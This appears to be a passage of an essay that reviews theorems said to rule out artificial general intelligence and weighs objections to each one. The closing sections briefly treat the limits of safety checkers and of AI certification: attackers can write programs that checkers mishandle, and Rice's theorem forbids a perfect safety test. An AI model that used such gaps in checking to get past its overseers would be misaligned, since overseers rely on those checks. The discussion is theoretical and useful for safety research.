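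Schlereth also assumes an infinite collection of problems that no program could list. But any problem that one person can give another in writing is a finite text, and a program can list all finite texts, starting with the shortest. A collection too large to list this way would include problems that nobody could give to a person in writing either.

He derives three more specific limits, and each has a counterexample:

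- He argues that a system with a fixed set of symbols can't form new concepts, so an AI trained only on Newton's physics couldn't arrive at relative time. But Einstein explained relative time with existing words and mathematical symbols, and a computer can encode any text with just two symbols.
- He argues that a system can't go beyond its initial rules. But a fixed program can write a new program and run it, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.
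- He argues that learning fails when outcomes vary so widely that their average is infinite. But suppose the chance that a company grows to more than *x* times its starting size is 1/*x*, for every *x* above 1. Average growth is then infinite, but the median company doubles in size, and anyone can estimate that from a sample.

Schlereth finally contrasts machines with people, who he thinks can decide, perhaps wrongly, in situations where an algorithm would keep computing. But π doesn't keep computing, because by definition it always gives an answer. Any program with a time limit can also act under uncertainty and turn out to be wrong. Schlereth requires machines to give nearly the best answer every time, but only requires people to give some answer. People would also fail the first requirement, and his theorem doesn't rule out machines that meet the second.

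### Is it too hard to learn human behaviour?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more serious argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist, but they argue that nobody could find one by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D* of situations paired with human behaviour. Each situation is a string of *n* bits, and for each one, certain behaviours count as human-like. Her task is to find a program of at most *K* bits that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than random choice would. The margin can be as small as 1/*n*², for example, which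 is one in a million for situations of 1,000 bits. She doesn't have to succeed every time, and her chance of success can be as small as that margin.

The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input consists of labelled examples, each a string of *n* bits with the label 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to determine which.

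If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to solve Hirahara's problem. She would run it on the examples several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best. The labels would be predictable if that program clearly beat a coin toss, and not otherwise. But under a standard conjecture about computation, no fast method solves Hirahara's problem, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that AI systems built within the next few decades will be "decoys" that don't capture human behaviour even approximately.

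### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that *D* changes meaning during the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, *D* can be any distribution from which a fast program can draw samples. The learning method therefore has to work on Hirahara's labels, which have nothing to do with people. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every rule that a fast program can follow, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. This leaves open whether a fast method can learn human behaviour.

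If the argument were valid, it would also rule out tasks that networks have already learned. Applied to the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs instead of human behaviour, it implies that no network can feasibly learn to classify them, yet networks learned to do so more than a decade ago. The same argument would apply even to judging whether a picture is mostly light or mostly dark.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. For instance, chess players make legal moves, and the photographs people look at have regular patterns of edges and surfaces. Guerzhoy compares ignoring this structure to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because logic puzzles in general are hard. A fast method always solves puzzles in which every rule mentions at most two letters.

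Van Rooij and colleagues say their result is a reliable lower bound on the real difficulty, because Dr. Ingenia works under much better conditions than any real engineer. Guerzhoy replies that they made her task easier in some ways but may have made it harder by requiring a method that works for arbitrary distributions.

The theorem's standard for success is also so low that a trivial program can meet it in practice. Suppose the situations are remarks in a conversation, and the possible behaviours are all strings of up to 100 characters. A person would almost never say a random string, but might reply "Sorry, could you say that again?" to almost any remark. A program that always gives this reply therefore does far better than chance, which contradicts the claim that real systems fail to meet the standard. The program is nothing like a human mind, so the standard can't distinguish human-like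 systems from others.

Van Rooij and colleagues also write that any such system will be wrong in exponentially many situations. That may be true without mattering much. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ situations of 1,000 bits, so a system that is wrong in only one in a trillion of them is still wrong in roughly 2⁹⁶⁰.

Guerzhoy notes that no method can learn to predict messages coded with a one-time pad, a random secret key as long as the message, if the training data leave out the key. One might try to repair the proof with this example of human behaviour that seems unlearnable, but Guerzhoy doesn't consider the failure interesting. Another person couldn't predict the messages either, and a system only has to make up its own key to behave like someone who uses a one-time pad.

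Fortnow (2026) argues more generally, in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, that learning systems deal with data of this kind by concentrating on distributions whose probabilities a computer can calculate. For someone without the key, the best model of the coded messages treats every letter as equally likely, which gives the right probabilities but doesn't predict any particular message.

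Guerzhoy thinks a valid proof that human behaviour isn't learnable would need a precise definition of "human-like" and would have to account for the patterns that particular learning methods favour. Nobody has supplied either, and he doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, so how much computation it would take to learn remains an open question.

### People have the same limits

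As Panigrahy and Sharan note, a central objection to Lucas and Penrose is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. The same objection applies to Schlereth and to anyone who infers from the halting problem that people can do something no machine can. People also can't learn every possible labelling from examples, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't distinguish them from machines.

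This objection is irrelevant when someone needs a task done perfectly, whether or not people can do it. If an airline wants software that never misses a dangerous fault, software that misses some is inadequate even if human inspectors do too. The objection also doesn't show that machines can match people, because two reasoners can share a limit and still differ greatly in other ways.

### Most of the theorems concern worst cases

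Turing, Gödel, Legg, and Panigrahy and Sharan each construct a case that defeats a given system, but none of them shows that such cases are common.

Lucas and Penrose argued that machines are limited in mathematics, where language models have recently made progress. *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (Nautilus, 2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, which had been open for 60 years. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. ChatGPT came up with the main logical step, and leading mathematicians verified it. Language models solved many other decades-old problems in the same few months.

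Gödel's theorem implies that every consistent system of the relevant kind leaves some statements unproved, but mathematicians mostly work on other statements. Language models' successes in mathematics show that an incompleteness theorem is a poor guide to how much mathematics a machine can do. They don't make a language model generally intelligent, and Nautilus reported on a new test in which some newer models appeared less intelligent than older ones.

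Arora, a researcher quoted in SciLogs' *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, sets a target for a "superhuman AI mathematician" that these theorems don't exclude. Over time, it would have to prove everything people have proved and more. He doesn't require perfection, because "it just has to be better than humans." People have proved only finitely many theorems, so no diagonal argument prevents a machine from proving all of them. Panigrahy and Sharan's target, human-level reasoning, is stricter because it also covers programs written to defeat the machine.

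The worst case matters when someone is looking for it. An attacker can write a program that a safety checker handles badly, even if such programs rarely turn up by accident. The objection about worst cases also doesn't apply to theorems about average error, such as Kalai and Vempala's bound for facts that appear only once in the training data.

### Real machines and tasks are finite

Undecidability concerns infinite collections of programs or inputs, but every person produces a finite number of words in a lifetime, so some table contains everything they will ever say. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Boyer raised this point against Lucas in 1983. Lucas replied that what matters is everything a living person *could* still say or do, not only what they end up saying.

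A larger table could cover those possibilities too, but nobody could build it. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ possible conversations of up to 1,000 characters, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A useful system therefore has to compute its answers with a program much smaller than such a table, and someone has to find that program.

Undecidability isn't a barrier for finite systems, but a problem can still take too much computation to solve, so the finiteness objection doesn't answer van Rooij and colleagues. Their theorem is about how quickly the difficulty of learning grows as situations become more complex. Even a valid theorem of that kind wouldn't settle whether a particular system is feasible, because it wouldn't give the amount of computation needed for situations of a particular size. For example, a task that takes twice as much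 computation with each extra bit can be feasible at 20 bits but infeasible at 200.

### AGI means human breadth

Schlereth's argument depends on a definition of AGI that covers every cognitive task. Most definitions are less demanding, including several collected by Goldfeder and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, Demis Hassabis asks for "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", and OpenAI's definition covers most economically valuable work. A system could meet any of these definitions and still abstain on a program designed to defeat it.

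Goldfeder and colleagues object that such definitions are inconsistent, because people aren't general either. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with a computer, and that people can't navigate by echoes as some animals do. "General" may be a poor word for people. But if people are specialists, a machine needs less breadth to match them, so their objection is no reason to think AGI is impossible.

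The most demanding definition in their collection comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their range includes every computable environment. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this as infeasible with finite resources. But Legg and Hutter's definition is a score that gives simpler environments more weight, so an agent can score high while doing badly in many complicated environments. A diagonal argument can show that no computable agent gets the maximum score, but it doesn't set a limit just above human level.

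Definitions also matter for other claims about advanced AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the unpredictability of superhuman AI in a table of results, with a question about what "superhuman" means.

### What the theorems still exclude

None of these objections makes perfect reliability possible. If people can ask a system whether any given program halts, it will give a wrong answer, abstain or never finish for some programs. This would be true even of a system that outperformed every person at every task, because Turing's proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm works or how capable it is.

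Complete certification is also impossible if there are no restrictions on the systems. Suppose a government wanted a test that passes every safe AI system and fails every unsafe one. If developers could submit any program, Rice's theorem would rule out such a test, even if the examiner were superintelligent. Even with limits on memory and input length, a perfect test could take far too long to run, so the government would probably have to accept a test that fails some safe systems.
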